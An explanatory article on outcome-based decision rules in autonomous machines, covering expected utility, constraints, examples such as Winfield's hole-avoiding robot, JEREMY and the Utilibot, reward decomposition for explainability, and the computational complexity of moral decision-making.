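# Consequentialist decision rules in autonomous machines: predictability, explainability and usefulness

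## What an outcome-based decision rule is

An outcome-based, or consequentialist, decision rule is a procedure in which a machine scores each available action by its predicted results and picks the one with the best score. Engineers have used such rules in research robots and in the design of aircraft collision avoidance systems. Researchers in machine ethics, which studies how machines can take moral considerations into account, disagree about how far people can predict, explain or rely on the choices these rules produce.

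A robot that detects a person walking towards a hole in the ground can stand still, turn away or step into the person's path. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) worked through this case in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, using four possible movements. They gave each movement two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
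|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot avoids the hole, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person before the fall |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

Their rule puts the person's safety before the robot's. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest danger score for the person, so here it moves ahead and to the right, even though this causes a collision.

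### The parts of the rule

This example contains most of the general rule: a list of options, a model that predicts each option's result (in this robot, a built-in simulator called the "consequence engine"), a number for how bad each result is, and an instruction for comparing the numbers. Only probabilities are missing, because each movement in the table has exactly one result. A real robot can seldom be that certain, because the person may notice the hole and stop.

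The usual way to bring in uncertainty is the expected utility of an action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines in substance as follows:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action and o is one of its possible outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that o occurs if the machine does a. U(o) is the utility of o, a number that measures how good or bad the outcome is. In a machine, a designer assigns this number. Σ means that the machine multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its utility and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

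Suppose the utility of an outcome is minus the total danger to the robot and the person, and p is the probability that the person keeps walking. Standing still then has an expected utility of −10p, since the person either falls (−10) or stops (0). Stepping into the path has a utility of −8, because the collision happens whether or not the person would have stopped. The robot should therefore step in only if p is above 0.8. If the designer counts only the danger to the person, the collision has a utility of −4 and the threshold drops to 0.4. A robot that estimates p at 0.6 would stand still under the first utility function but step in under the second, even though its sensors and predictions are the same.

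Both scales put the outcomes in the same order: no harm, then a collision, then a fall. The order alone does not settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10, staying dry with one 5 and getting wet 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the values are 8, 4 and 2, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which option comes out higher. The choice does depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, which a designer has to set.

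The probabilities need building too. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, describe an imaginary hospital robot that receives a patient's request without learning whether the patient wants a glass of water or needs resuscitation. The robot has to combine its uncertainty about the present with its uncertainty about the effects of its action:

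P(o | a) = Σ P(s | k) × P(o | a, s)

In this formula, k stands for the facts the robot has and s for a state of the world compatible with them. The sum runs over all such states. The probabilities might come from past statistics.

Some outcome-based rules do not use expected utility. The hole robot, for example, chooses by predicted results alone, but it puts the person's safety ahead of its own instead of adding the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), divides the formula into the utilities, the probabilities and the instruction to maximise the weighted sum, and describes challenges to each. Some goods may have infinite value or be impossible to compare, some probabilities may be too vague to express as a single number, and a cautious agent may want to give bad outcomes extra weight. A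 designer who accepts one of these challenges can change that part of the formula and keep the rest.

### Constraints and mixed designs

A constraint is a condition that rules out an action no matter how much good the action would do. The idea comes from deontology, the family of moral theories that judge choices by something other than the states of affairs they bring about. In the most familiar versions of deontology, some choices are forbidden however good their effects (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*, 2007). Some deontologists, however, allow a constraint to give way when nothing else would avert a catastrophe (McNaughton and Rawling, *Deontological ethics*, 2011).

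If the hole robot has the constraint "never collide with a person", it loses the option of moving ahead and right, and the person falls into the hole under each of the three remaining movements. Giving collisions a very low utility would not be equivalent to the constraint, because a large enough or likely enough benefit could still outweigh it.

Many proposals combine the two in a mixed design, which discards some actions by constraints and ranks the rest by outcomes. In the simplest version that Baum and colleagues describe, the hospital robot can either answer a request or go and recharge. If the request is urgent, a filter removes the option to recharge. If the request is minor and the battery would not last for the task and the trip back to the charger, the filter removes the option to answer. In all other cases, the robot chooses the option with the higher expected utility and picks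 at random if they tie.

Baum and colleagues justify the filter with a case in which the robot has enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it but not enough to return to the charger afterwards. If more emergencies are likely later, recharging now can have the higher expected utility. They argue that the robot should not leave, partly because people who saw it turn away from a dying patient would stop trusting it.

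Several constraints applied together as a filter may rule out every action, so a designer who wants the robot to keep working must choose constraints that always permit at least one. The filter also needs facts that the robot may lack. The hospital robot, for example, is not told how urgent a request is, because patients could mark everything as urgent. For this situation, Baum and colleagues replace the strict filter with weighted arguments, and under some weightings many minor principles can together outweigh an important one. A constraint that has to operate on probabilities can therefore become another factor that the machine trades off.

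A robot can also use prediction to filter its possible actions. In the safety architecture that Winfield outlines in Robohub's *Ethical robots*, the robot simulates its possible next actions and blocks the unsafe ones, and its ordinary controller then chooses among the rest.

### A decision procedure is not a moral theory

In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. This view is a criterion of rightness because it states what makes an act right, whereas a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the difference with golf. The laws of physics govern the ball's flight, but golfers do not need to calculate forces when they plan a shot. Likewise, total return is the criterion of a good investment, but the best procedure for most investors may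 be to buy an index fund.

Most consequentialists do not offer their principle as a procedure for making decisions. The classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick denied that people must consider the general good in every decision, and later utilitarians add that people who try to calculate utilities often get them badly wrong. Hooker explains in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* why consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure in which rules dominate. A consequentialist could therefore want robots to follow fixed rules if robots that calculate consequences turn out to do more harm.

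An engineer can also install an outcome-based rule without accepting consequentialism. Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on decision-making systems for aircraft and other machines, traces the rule to economics in Stanford HAI's *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022). In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for rational preference. One is that someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cookies must prefer apples to cookies. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms can express those preferences as utilities and choose by maximising expected utility, without making any moral assumptions.

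In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes a modest moral claim that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper made for the hole robot. Any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so the robot responds to one kind of moral consideration. Its makers need not claim that it chooses the right action all things considered. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes much further and proposes consequentialism as the basis for machine ethics. Objections to that proposal do not automatically count against a machine that merely uses an outcome-based decision rule.

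The two also differ because some consequentialists judge an act by what actually happens. On their view, a woman who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home acts wrongly, though blamelessly, if the bus then crashes. A machine can only work with predictions, so it may follow its procedure without error and still act wrongly by this standard.

### Predictability

Whether a machine is predictable depends on who is predicting and what they are trying to predict. A designer may want to foresee the choice the machine will make in a given situation. With an outcome-based rule, this can be hard even for a designer who wrote every line of it. Winfield and colleagues described some of their own robot's results as surprising. This unpredictability is partly intended. Kochenderfer argues for computed decisions on the grounds that no human designer of a self-driving car can anticipate every traffic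 scenario or sensor failure, so the machine has to work out a response that nobody wrote down.

A bystander near the hole sees only a robot heading straight for a collision and has no access to its estimate of p or its danger scores. Baum and colleagues argue that their kind of system lets a person work out, independently of the robot and before it acts, how likely each option is. This holds for someone who knows the probabilities and the principles, but a patient in a hospital corridor would not know them.

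A guarantee is a statement that some property holds in all cases, for example that the robot never drives into the hole. The main way to obtain one is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property. A guarantee does not require foresight of each action. When two permitted actions tie and the hospital robot picks at random, nobody can foresee the pick, but a filter with correct information still excludes every forbidden action. Foresight is also possible without a guarantee, since a designer who has watched a hundred runs may guess the next one correctly.

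### Explainability, transparency and justification

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) argues that even verified ethical behaviour does not justify trust in a machine unless the machine can also explain its decisions.

Explainability is how well the machine, or a tool attached to it, can give the machine's reasons in terms a person understands. Transparency means that people can inspect the machine's workings. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) calls for transparency in the algorithms, the data and where the data came from. A complete log of the hole robot's simulations would be transparent, but it would probably mean nothing to the person the robot knocked over. A system that nobody can inspect can still produce a fluent explanation. Baum and colleagues worry that when a machine has learned components, an explanation put together after the decision may not reflect the real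 reasons for it. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision.

Justifying a choice means showing that it was a good one. The robot might report, accurately and clearly, that it hit the person because a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, but this does not show that 4 is the right score for knocking someone over. Winfield concedes that the robot cannot justify its decisions after the fact, so he does not count it as a full ethical agent, the philosopher James Moor's term for an agent that can make moral judgements and account for them.

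People need explanations most when a machine does something that looks wrong. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) treats an explanation of the machine's ethical principles as crucial when its plan violates a norm. The collision at the hole is such a case, because it looks like a malfunction or an attack to anyone who doesn't know that the machine predicted a fall.

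### Useful results, and the dispute

"Useful" can mean that the rule leads to better outcomes than a rival rule would. Kochenderfer makes this claim for aircraft collision avoidance, where analyses found the computed systems safer and more efficient than what a team of people could have designed unaided. Such a comparison needs a measure that supporters of both rules accept. If the measure is the utility function that one of the rules maximises, the comparison favours that rule.

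It can also mean that people accept the decisions. Dignum cites an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people expected robots to act, and blamed them more for failing to act than for acting. Other cited work found that people choose differently for a self-driving car depending on whether they take the public's position or the car owner's. Dignum warns that social acceptance does not always imply moral acceptability, or vice versa.

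A machine can also be useful for what its builders learn about ethics. The hole robot's programmers had to decide how bad a collision is compared with a fall, and whose danger comes first. Baum and colleagues similarly use their hospital robot as a toy example to show what a moral framework for machines would need. A robot can be useful in this way even if it is unfit for a hospital. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, says that the hole robot is not ethical in any sense an ethicist would have to accept, but that even minimally ethical robots could be useful.

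Supporters of outcome-based rules start from what engineers can build. Winfield argues that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one that acts on duties or virtues. Kochenderfer adds that computers handle rare events and crowded situations better than people do, and some supporters hold that the stored scores explain each choice. Baum and colleagues reply that any assignment of utilities will plausibly give the wrong action the highest score in some cases, and that people want certain actions forbidden in advance. Dignum argues that the consequences of an action have no natural end in space or time, so somebody has to decide how far the machine's predictions extend, though checking duties for consistency raises a similar difficulty. Sharkey considers it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence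 than to keep trying to give it to them.

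## The argument that calculated outcomes make decisions explainable

An outcome-based machine predicts and scores the results of its options before it acts. If its designers store these calculations, anyone who questions a decision can find out which results the machine predicted, how much weight it gave each one and how close the rejected options' scores were to that of the chosen one.

This requires a machine that can estimate consequences, as the hole robot does by simulation. Winfield reports on Robohub that Rebecca Reilly-Cooper expected any moral philosopher to object that the robot's design presupposes consequentialism. Her modest claim that consequences are one moral consideration among others avoids the objection, but it limits what the robot's scores can explain. They can show that the robot took predicted danger into account, but they contain no information about promises it may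 have broken.

The robot falls short of Moor's full ethical agent, but Winfield places it well above most machines on Moor's scale. A knife has ethical effects but no ethical design, whereas the design of the blunt plastic knife on an airliner makes harm less likely. Moor reserves the term "explicit ethical agent" for machines that reason about ethics, and Winfield includes the hole robot because it compares the predicted results of its options. He still calls it an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow the rules in its code.

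### JEREMY: moral arithmetic in a program

JEREMY, a much simpler program that Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, shows what an explanation from stored scores would look like. It follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, which they trace to Jeremy Bentham. According to this theory, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, with everyone affected counting equally.

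JEREMY has no sensors and makes no predictions. It asks a user to describe an action, name a person it affects and estimate how much pleasure or displeasure that person would feel. The user chooses from five levels, which the program converts to numbers: very pleasurable (2), somewhat pleasurable (1), neither (0), somewhat displeasurable (−1) and very displeasurable (−2). The user also says whether this effect is very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). After collecting these answers for every person and every action, the program calculates

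Net pleasure(a) = Σ vᵢ(a) × pᵢ(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is the pleasure value for person i if someone performs action a, and pᵢ(a) is its likelihood. The program presents the action with the highest total, or all the top actions if they tie. The formula simplifies expected utility by including only one possible effect per person. If that effect does not occur, the person contributes nothing to the sum.

Suppose a carer is deciding whether to wake a sleeping patient to check that all is well. Waking the patient would very probably annoy them a little and has a fair chance of greatly relieving the carer. If left asleep, the patient will very probably enjoy the rest, but there is a small chance that the carer will become very distressed.

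| Action | Patient | Carer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake the patient | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Let the patient sleep | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | 0.4 |

JEREMY would recommend letting the patient sleep. The bottom row itemises that option's score as 0.8 for the patient's rest minus 0.4 for the risk of distress to the carer. To explain why it didn't recommend waking the patient, the program can subtract the top row from the bottom one. Sleep is better for the patient by 1.6 and worse for the carer by 1.4, a net advantage of 0.2. This contrastive explanation is faithful because the program chose using only these numbers.

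If the carer's distress is "somewhat likely" instead of "not very likely", its likelihood rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the carer's entry falls to −1.0 and the total for sleep drops to −0.2. Waking the patient still scores 0.2, so it becomes the recommendation. The two options tie at a likelihood of 0.3, which users cannot select in JEREMY. A user who thinks the chance is about 30% has to round it up or down, and the direction of rounding determines the recommendation.

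Changing the scale has a similar effect. If the programmers had made "very" worth three times as much as "somewhat" instead of twice, waking would score 0.7 and sleep 0.2, even with the original likelihoods.

### What the machine adds to the sum

Anderson and colleagues argue that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, given the same data, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, while people tend to estimate. A programmer can also make the machine impartial and have it consider all possible actions. They make these claims about an ideal system, and JEREMY falls short of it in ways that affect its explanations.

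JEREMY's arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are rough estimates. It weighs the patient and the carer equally but leaves out anyone the user forgets to enter, such as a neighbour. It also compares only the actions the user thought of. In the example, the carer might be able to look in without waking anyone. If this left the patient unaffected and had the same chance of relieving the carer, it would score 1.0 and beat both original options. An explanation that compares waking with sleep would not show that this option was missing.

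The team later gave up hedonistic act utilitarianism because most ethicists think it can permit violations of individual rights, but others still cite the program in support of outcome-based machines. *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics* (Della Foresta, 2020) says the program shows that computers can work out right actions consistently and completely. The paper adds that a theory with a single standard always gives an unambiguous answer, whereas duties can conflict and leave a machine without an answer.

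In the essay's example, two self-driving cars that can communicate are on a crowded motorway, one with five occupants and the other with one. A third vehicle veers towards the car with five. At least one person is harmed if the car with one occupant drives itself off the road, and more than five are harmed if it stays where it is. A contrastive explanation for leaving the road is easy to give, because at least one person is harmed instead of more than five.

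The choice becomes harder if the manufacturer has programmed the single-occupant car to protect its passenger. The other car must then either hold its course or change speed, and Della Foresta's table gives "more than five" harmed for both. A consequentialist machine can't choose between them from those figures, so it needs finer estimates or a way to break ties. Della Foresta also equates consistency with predictability. The rule is consistent because the same inputs always give the same answer, but the lone passenger could not foresee being driven off the road without knowing about the third vehicle and the number of people in the other car.

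### The Utilibot: a household robot on paper

In JEREMY, a person supplies every prediction, but a working robot would need to make its own. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) describes how one might do so. The Utilibot was meant to do household chores and respond to medical emergencies, choosing the actions that best served human well-being. The design was published in the same artificial intelligence symposium collection as an early paper by the JEREMY team (AAAI, 2005).

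The decision-making system has four parts.

| Part | What it represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User Network | The person's health | Probability of a stroke, given high blood pressure |
| Environment Network | Hazards in the home | Probability of a fall, given a wet floor |
| Decision Network | Available actions and the utility of their results | Heating water for tea |
| Planner | Sequences of actions | Reaching a telephone in an emergency |

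The User Network and the Environment Network are Bayesian networks, which link causes to effects and store the probability of each effect given its causes. The two networks also project the situation forward in time, so the robot can estimate the person's likely next state of health. The data would come from a medical questionnaire, sensors in the home and a wearable monitor that measures heart activity, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen.

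The Decision Network adds actions and utilities, which is enough to find the best single decision. Many tasks need a series of decisions, so the Planner converts the network into a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action and the reward for being in each state. An algorithm then works out a policy, meaning the best action in every state the robot might enter.

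Cloos proposed three chores for the robot's first version: mopping the floor, making tea and cleaning the kitchen countertop. They correspond to three main causes of fatal accidents at home: falls, fires or burns, and poisoning. The robot would mop when the person was least likely to walk across the wet floor, and could ask whether they planned to enter the kitchen in the next twenty minutes. It would check that the stove was off after making tea. A negative reward for spraying food would keep cleaning chemicals away from anything the person might eat. If the robot detected a stroke, it would call the emergency services, give oxygen and transmit the person's vital signs.

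A robot built this way would have the information for a good explanation. If asked why it had not mopped at noon, it could cite the probability that someone would cross the kitchen, the probability of a fall on a wet floor and the harm a fall would do. However, Cloos describes no component for giving such answers, and the Utilibot was a design on paper with no experimental results. The first version would have monitored only one person. Only the third version would have weighed one person's well-being against another's, as JEREMY does in every calculation.

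### Where the numbers come from

The Utilibot would take its probabilities from experts, case studies and medical statistics, and adjust them to the individual. Its utilities would run from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. Cloos argues that this scale is not arbitrary, because the best values for vital signs are the same across the human species. A temperature of 108°F (42°C) or more, which Cloos treats as fatal, would score −1000, and a high fever of 104°F (40°C) might score −800.

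Biology may fix the two ends of the scale, but not the values in between. Suppose the robot can leave a person with a certain fever of 104°F or give a drug that kills with probability p and otherwise restores perfect health. The drug has an expected utility of 1000 − 2000p, which is higher than the fever's −800 whenever p is below 0.9. The robot would therefore accept an 89% risk of death to avoid the fever. It could explain this choice accurately and in full, but the explanation would mainly show that −800 was a bad value for the fever.

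*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* defends a utilitarian machine against the more basic complaint that moral values cannot be turned into numbers. To illustrate the complaint, it imagines a friend who arrives fifteen minutes late for a wedding and offers $15 in compensation. Any sum would be insulting, because it treats friendship as something to pay for. The paper replies that machines based on duties need numbers too, and that patients can rate their pain from 1 to 10 when a doctor asks, even if they can only give a range such as 4 to 6.

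The comparison with pain makes scoring look feasible, but a decision can change within an estimated range, as it did for the likelihood of the carer's distress. A machine could address this by reporting the range of inputs over which its choice stays the same. By the paper's standard, a care machine should also give reasons that no reasonable and informed person could reject. An itemised sum alone does not meet that standard, because a reasonable person could reject the figure of −800.

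### Splitting a long score into parts

JEREMY's example has four products, but a planner may combine thousands of predicted results into one total, too many for a person to check. Researchers have worked on this problem mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Many such machines estimate a Q-value, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and then following the machine's usual policy. Later rewards normally count for less.

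Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, illustrate the difficulty with a racing game. When a car swerves, its Q-values show that it preferred to swerve, but they do not show whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle. The remedy is to divide the reward into meaningful types, such as progress and crashes, and learn a separate Q-value for each type c:

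Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the machine prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the method subtracts one set of components from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Reward decomposition uses the same subtraction as the patient example, with types of reward in place of people. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, find it appealing because it avoids some of the problems of rationalising behaviour after the fact. In their worked example from a video game, a machine compares moving left with moving left while firing, and the rewards have two components, Gopher and Ground. Moving left scores 0.882 on Gopher and 0.683 on Ground, while moving left and firing scores 0.486 and 0.730. Moving left is ahead by 0.396 on Gopher and behind by only 0.047 on Ground, so the Gopher component accounts for the machine's preference for moving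 left.

Decomposition is now the usual way to explain a learned choice by its rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found ten works that explain actions in terms of expected reward, and eight of them use decomposition. In one of the eight, the explanation compares two robot speeds across four types of reward in a task shared by a person and a robot. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* applies a similar idea to Markov decision processes, the kind of model the Utilibot's Planner uses. It explains a plan by its trade-offs between objectives such as execution time and energy use.

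Even a decomposed score can have too many parts to read. Erwig and Kumar (2022), in *Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, shorten the list by finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In their example, a buyer scores cars on price, fuel efficiency, safety and comfort. A BMW gets 0.95 and a Honda gets 0.89. The BMW scores 0.01 lower on price and 0.03 lower on fuel efficiency, but 0.07 higher on safety and 0.03 higher on comfort. Its advantage on safety alone outweighs the combined disadvantage of 0.04, so the explanation can leave out comfort.

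In tests on randomly generated decisions, this method removed about 55 to 60% of the components on average, even when the top two options were within 1% of each other. But it removed fewer as the options got closer, and close decisions are often the ones that people question. In Erwig and Kumar's analysis of bridge materials, for example, reinforced concrete scored 0.3204 and prestressed concrete 0.3194. Reinforced concrete was worse on maintenance by 0.0339 and better on the other five criteria by a total of 0.0349. Leaving out even the smallest of those five advantages would reverse the result, so the shortest sufficient explanation has to include all five.

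A designer can also split a score by time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) divides a Q-value into the rewards predicted for each future step. This could help a person see whether a robot is accepting a small loss now for a benefit later, which a split by type of reward would not show.

### When the parts are learned

In JEREMY, a user can trace every number to an answer that someone typed in. A learned component, by contrast, is an estimate, and it can be wrong even when the sum is right. Juozapaitis and colleagues found an example in a small grid world containing cliffs, gold and treasure. They trained a machine with an existing method, HRA, which learns each component as if the machine will later act only to collect that type of reward. When the machine was directly below the treasure, it kept moving right, into a wall,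 instead of up to the treasure.

The components showed the cause. Moving up would end the game with only the treasure. After any other move, the treasure component still predicted the treasure and the gold component predicted gold, although the two predictions relied on incompatible plans. The decomposition was faithful to the numbers that produced the choice, but it gave a false forecast of what the machine would go on to do. An engineer could use it to find the fault, while an ordinary user might have believed that the machine would collect the gold.

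The researchers' own method trains every component on the assumption that the machine will next take the action with the best total. They proved that the components converge to the correct values when the machine stores a separate value for each state and action. The proof does not cover the neural networks that larger problems need, but a version using a network came close to the correct values in the grid world.

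Errors can also remain in a machine that performs well. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained a machine to play a strategy game with six types of reward and a separate neural network for each. The machine appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no alternative. Yet its scores for attacking an enemy often included a large penalty for damaging friendly units. This happened because the training method produced values for a player that sometimes made random moves. A bar chart of the score's components revealed the error, which the total score would have hidden.

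Decomposition also leaves each component's values unexplained. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), separate neural networks assign values to every pixel of an image, and the robot acts at the pixel with the highest total. A person can see that one component gave a particular spot a high value, but not what in the image led to that value.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) combines several methods to fill such gaps. A language model reads the code for a machine's reward function and rewrites it to report each meaningful component separately. The system can then split the expected score by component or by time. A programmer can check that the new components add up to the original reward, but this does not show that the language model has labelled them sensibly. To explain which facts about the situation influenced an action, the system uses DeepSHAP, which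 estimates how much each input contributed to a neural network's output. DeepSHAP approximates these contributions after the fact, so this part of the explanation lacks the direct link to the decision that made JEREMY's sum faithful.

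## Limits on computing and predicting consequences

JEREMY and the Utilibot evaluate only a short list of actions and a few effects of each. Allen, Varner and Zinser objected in 2000, in Cloos's paraphrase, that a machine guided by consequences would need to calculate all the consequences of all its actions for everyone affected, for all time, which is impossible. A related objection is that utilitarianism requires the action that will actually turn out best, so the machine would have to know the future.

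Cloos answers both objections by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A designer can keep utility as the criterion and have the robot choose by expected utility, using whatever outcomes and probabilities it can handle.

This reply refutes the claim that an outcome-based machine is impossible in principle, but it does not show that the machine's approximations are any good. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation reaches only 50. Somebody then has to decide whether 50 is acceptable. In a real case, nobody could measure the shortfall without doing the full calculation that the machine skipped. Supporters therefore have to compare the machine with a feasible alternative, such as a human carer or a list of fixed rules.

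Cloos concedes that the number of possible emergencies and injuries is exponential, and so proposes to start in a laboratory home full of sensors. The reply is most convincing in such a setting, where designers can list most of what might go wrong.

### How fast the calculation grows

Suppose a robot can simulate 30 possible actions every half second. To look two actions ahead, it has to consider all 30 options again after each first action, which gives 30² = 900 sequences.

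| Actions ahead | Simulations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Half a second |
| 2 | 900 | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 27,000 | 7½ minutes |
| 4 | 810,000 | 3¾ hours |

A person walks about 20 metres in the 15 seconds it takes to plan two actions, so even that plan could come too late to keep someone out of a hole. A computer 1,000 times faster would get through the three-action sequences in just under half a second, but the four-action sequences would still take 13.5 seconds. Uncertainty increases the time further. If every action has two possible results, the robot must follow 60 branches at each step instead of 30, and looking three actions ahead takes the original computer an hour.

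These figures assume that the robot simulates every sequence separately and that a long sequence takes no more time than a short one. Practical planners drop unpromising branches early and reuse results when two sequences lead to the same situation. This can save a great deal of computation, but the amount depends on the problem.

### What the formal results assume

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, surveyed which moral decision problems meet this standard.

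The simplest case assumes the machine has an oracle that instantly returns the value of any option. Finding the best of n single actions then takes a number of steps proportional to n, and finding the best plan of up to two different actions takes roughly n². If a plan can contain any number of the n actions, the machine has to compare about 2ⁿ plans. If the order of actions also matters, the number grows like n!, the product of all whole numbers up to n. Four actions give 15 plans, or 64 if order matters, while ten actions give 1,023, or 9,864,100 if order matters.

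This result assumes that the machine must find the best plan, that it cannot repeat an action and that the world does not change while it calculates. It also assumes that the value of a combination of actions may differ from the sum of their separate values. If the values added up, the machine could judge each action separately. They often don't add up in medicine, where two drugs that each help a patient can be dangerous together.

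A real machine has no oracle and must work out probabilities. The Utilibot would do this with Bayesian networks. Calculating an exact probability in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Approximating the probability is also NP-hard in general. Stenseke assumes, as most computer scientists do, that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems.

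Some networks are much easier, such as a chain in which each event depends only on the one before. Efficient approximation is also possible if the network contains no probabilities close to zero. A home robot's network may not meet that condition, because the events the robot most needs to predict, such as fires and strokes, are rare.

Planning gets harder still when the robot cannot observe everything that matters. It must then track all the situations it might be in and choose actions partly for the information they will provide. With a limited horizon, finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With an unlimited horizon, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Cloos avoids this difficulty in the laboratory, where sensors would let the robot observe every relevant state,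 but describes an ordinary home as only partly observable.

People complicate planning further because they also make predictions about the robot. In one method that Stenseke describes, a robot that considers four models of another agent at each of four levels of "she thinks that I think" has to solve 256 of these PSPACE-complete planning problems. The robot's own actions can also make its forecast wrong. If the person near the hole sees the robot coming and stops, the prediction that justified the collision would have been correct only if the robot had stayed still.

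Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results support this for machines that must find the best action in every case. However, they describe worst cases and do not show that any particular small problem is hard. Stenseke also notes that learning systems outperform people at Go, though Go has a simple board and a clear measure of success, which moral problems often lack.

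Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues from this proof that artificial agents cannot reason morally as humans do, and so cannot make genuine moral judgements. Even if this is right, a robot can still make decisions, because a planner with a time limit always stops and acts on the best option it has found by then.

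### Whether rules escape the same limits

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) mathematically tested the seemingly obvious idea that following a rule takes less computing than predicting the future. They analysed how hard it is to check a finished plan against different moral principles. In their model, every action has known effects, outside events happen at set times, and a designer has given a utility to each action and each fact. A plan's value is the total utility of the facts that hold at the end.

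| Principle | What the checker must establish | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in the plan is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Leaving out actions, in any combination, would not remove a harm that holds at the end | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would avoid a harm that holds at the end | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable final state has a higher total utility | PSPACE-complete |

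For a plan of 20 actions, the deontological check looks up 20 values. The do-no-harm check may have to consider 2²⁰ ways of leaving actions out, which is more than a million. The plan fails if leaving out any combination of actions removes the harm. A computer can verify one such combination quickly, but ruling out all of them may take an exponential search, as is typical of co-NP-complete problems. The utilitarian check has to consider everything else the robot could have done. This also weakens Cloos's reply, because in the worst case a machine cannot efficiently confirm that a plan meets the criterion of rightness, even when given the plan.

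A rule that names an action, such as "Never push a person", therefore takes much less computation to check than one that refers to effects, such as "Never cause harm". Asimov's law, which also forbids a robot to let harm happen, is in the same complexity class as maximising utility. All these results are for the worst case in a fully known world. In the trolley problem, where a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, any of the principles is easy to apply because there are only two final states to compare.

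The deontological check takes little computation, but it also relies on values that people assigned beforehand. Lindner and colleagues gave pulling the trolley's lever a value of 0 and pushing a man off a bridge a value of −1, and the checker only reads these values. Stenseke similarly argues that rules of the form "in situation X, do Y" are fast only if the machine recognises X correctly and Y is the right response in every instance of X. Storing a response to every situation in advance would require more than a trillion responses for a machine with only 40 yes-or-no sensor readings.

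Rules that take account of other people need even more knowledge. One version of the Golden Rule in Stenseke's survey requires an agent to check each action against the preferences of everyone else. With two actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people, this takes 80 billion steps. A modern computer can manage that, but collecting the preferences would be harder.

Fixed rules reduce the computation needed at the moment of decision, but the machine may miss a better outcome that further calculation would have found. Relying on such rules reflects what Stenseke calls "optimistic conservatism", the assumption that a rule that has worked so far exists for good reasons. Testing that assumption means comparing the rule with its alternatives, which requires the calculation that the rule was supposed to avoid.

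### Consequences too distant to know

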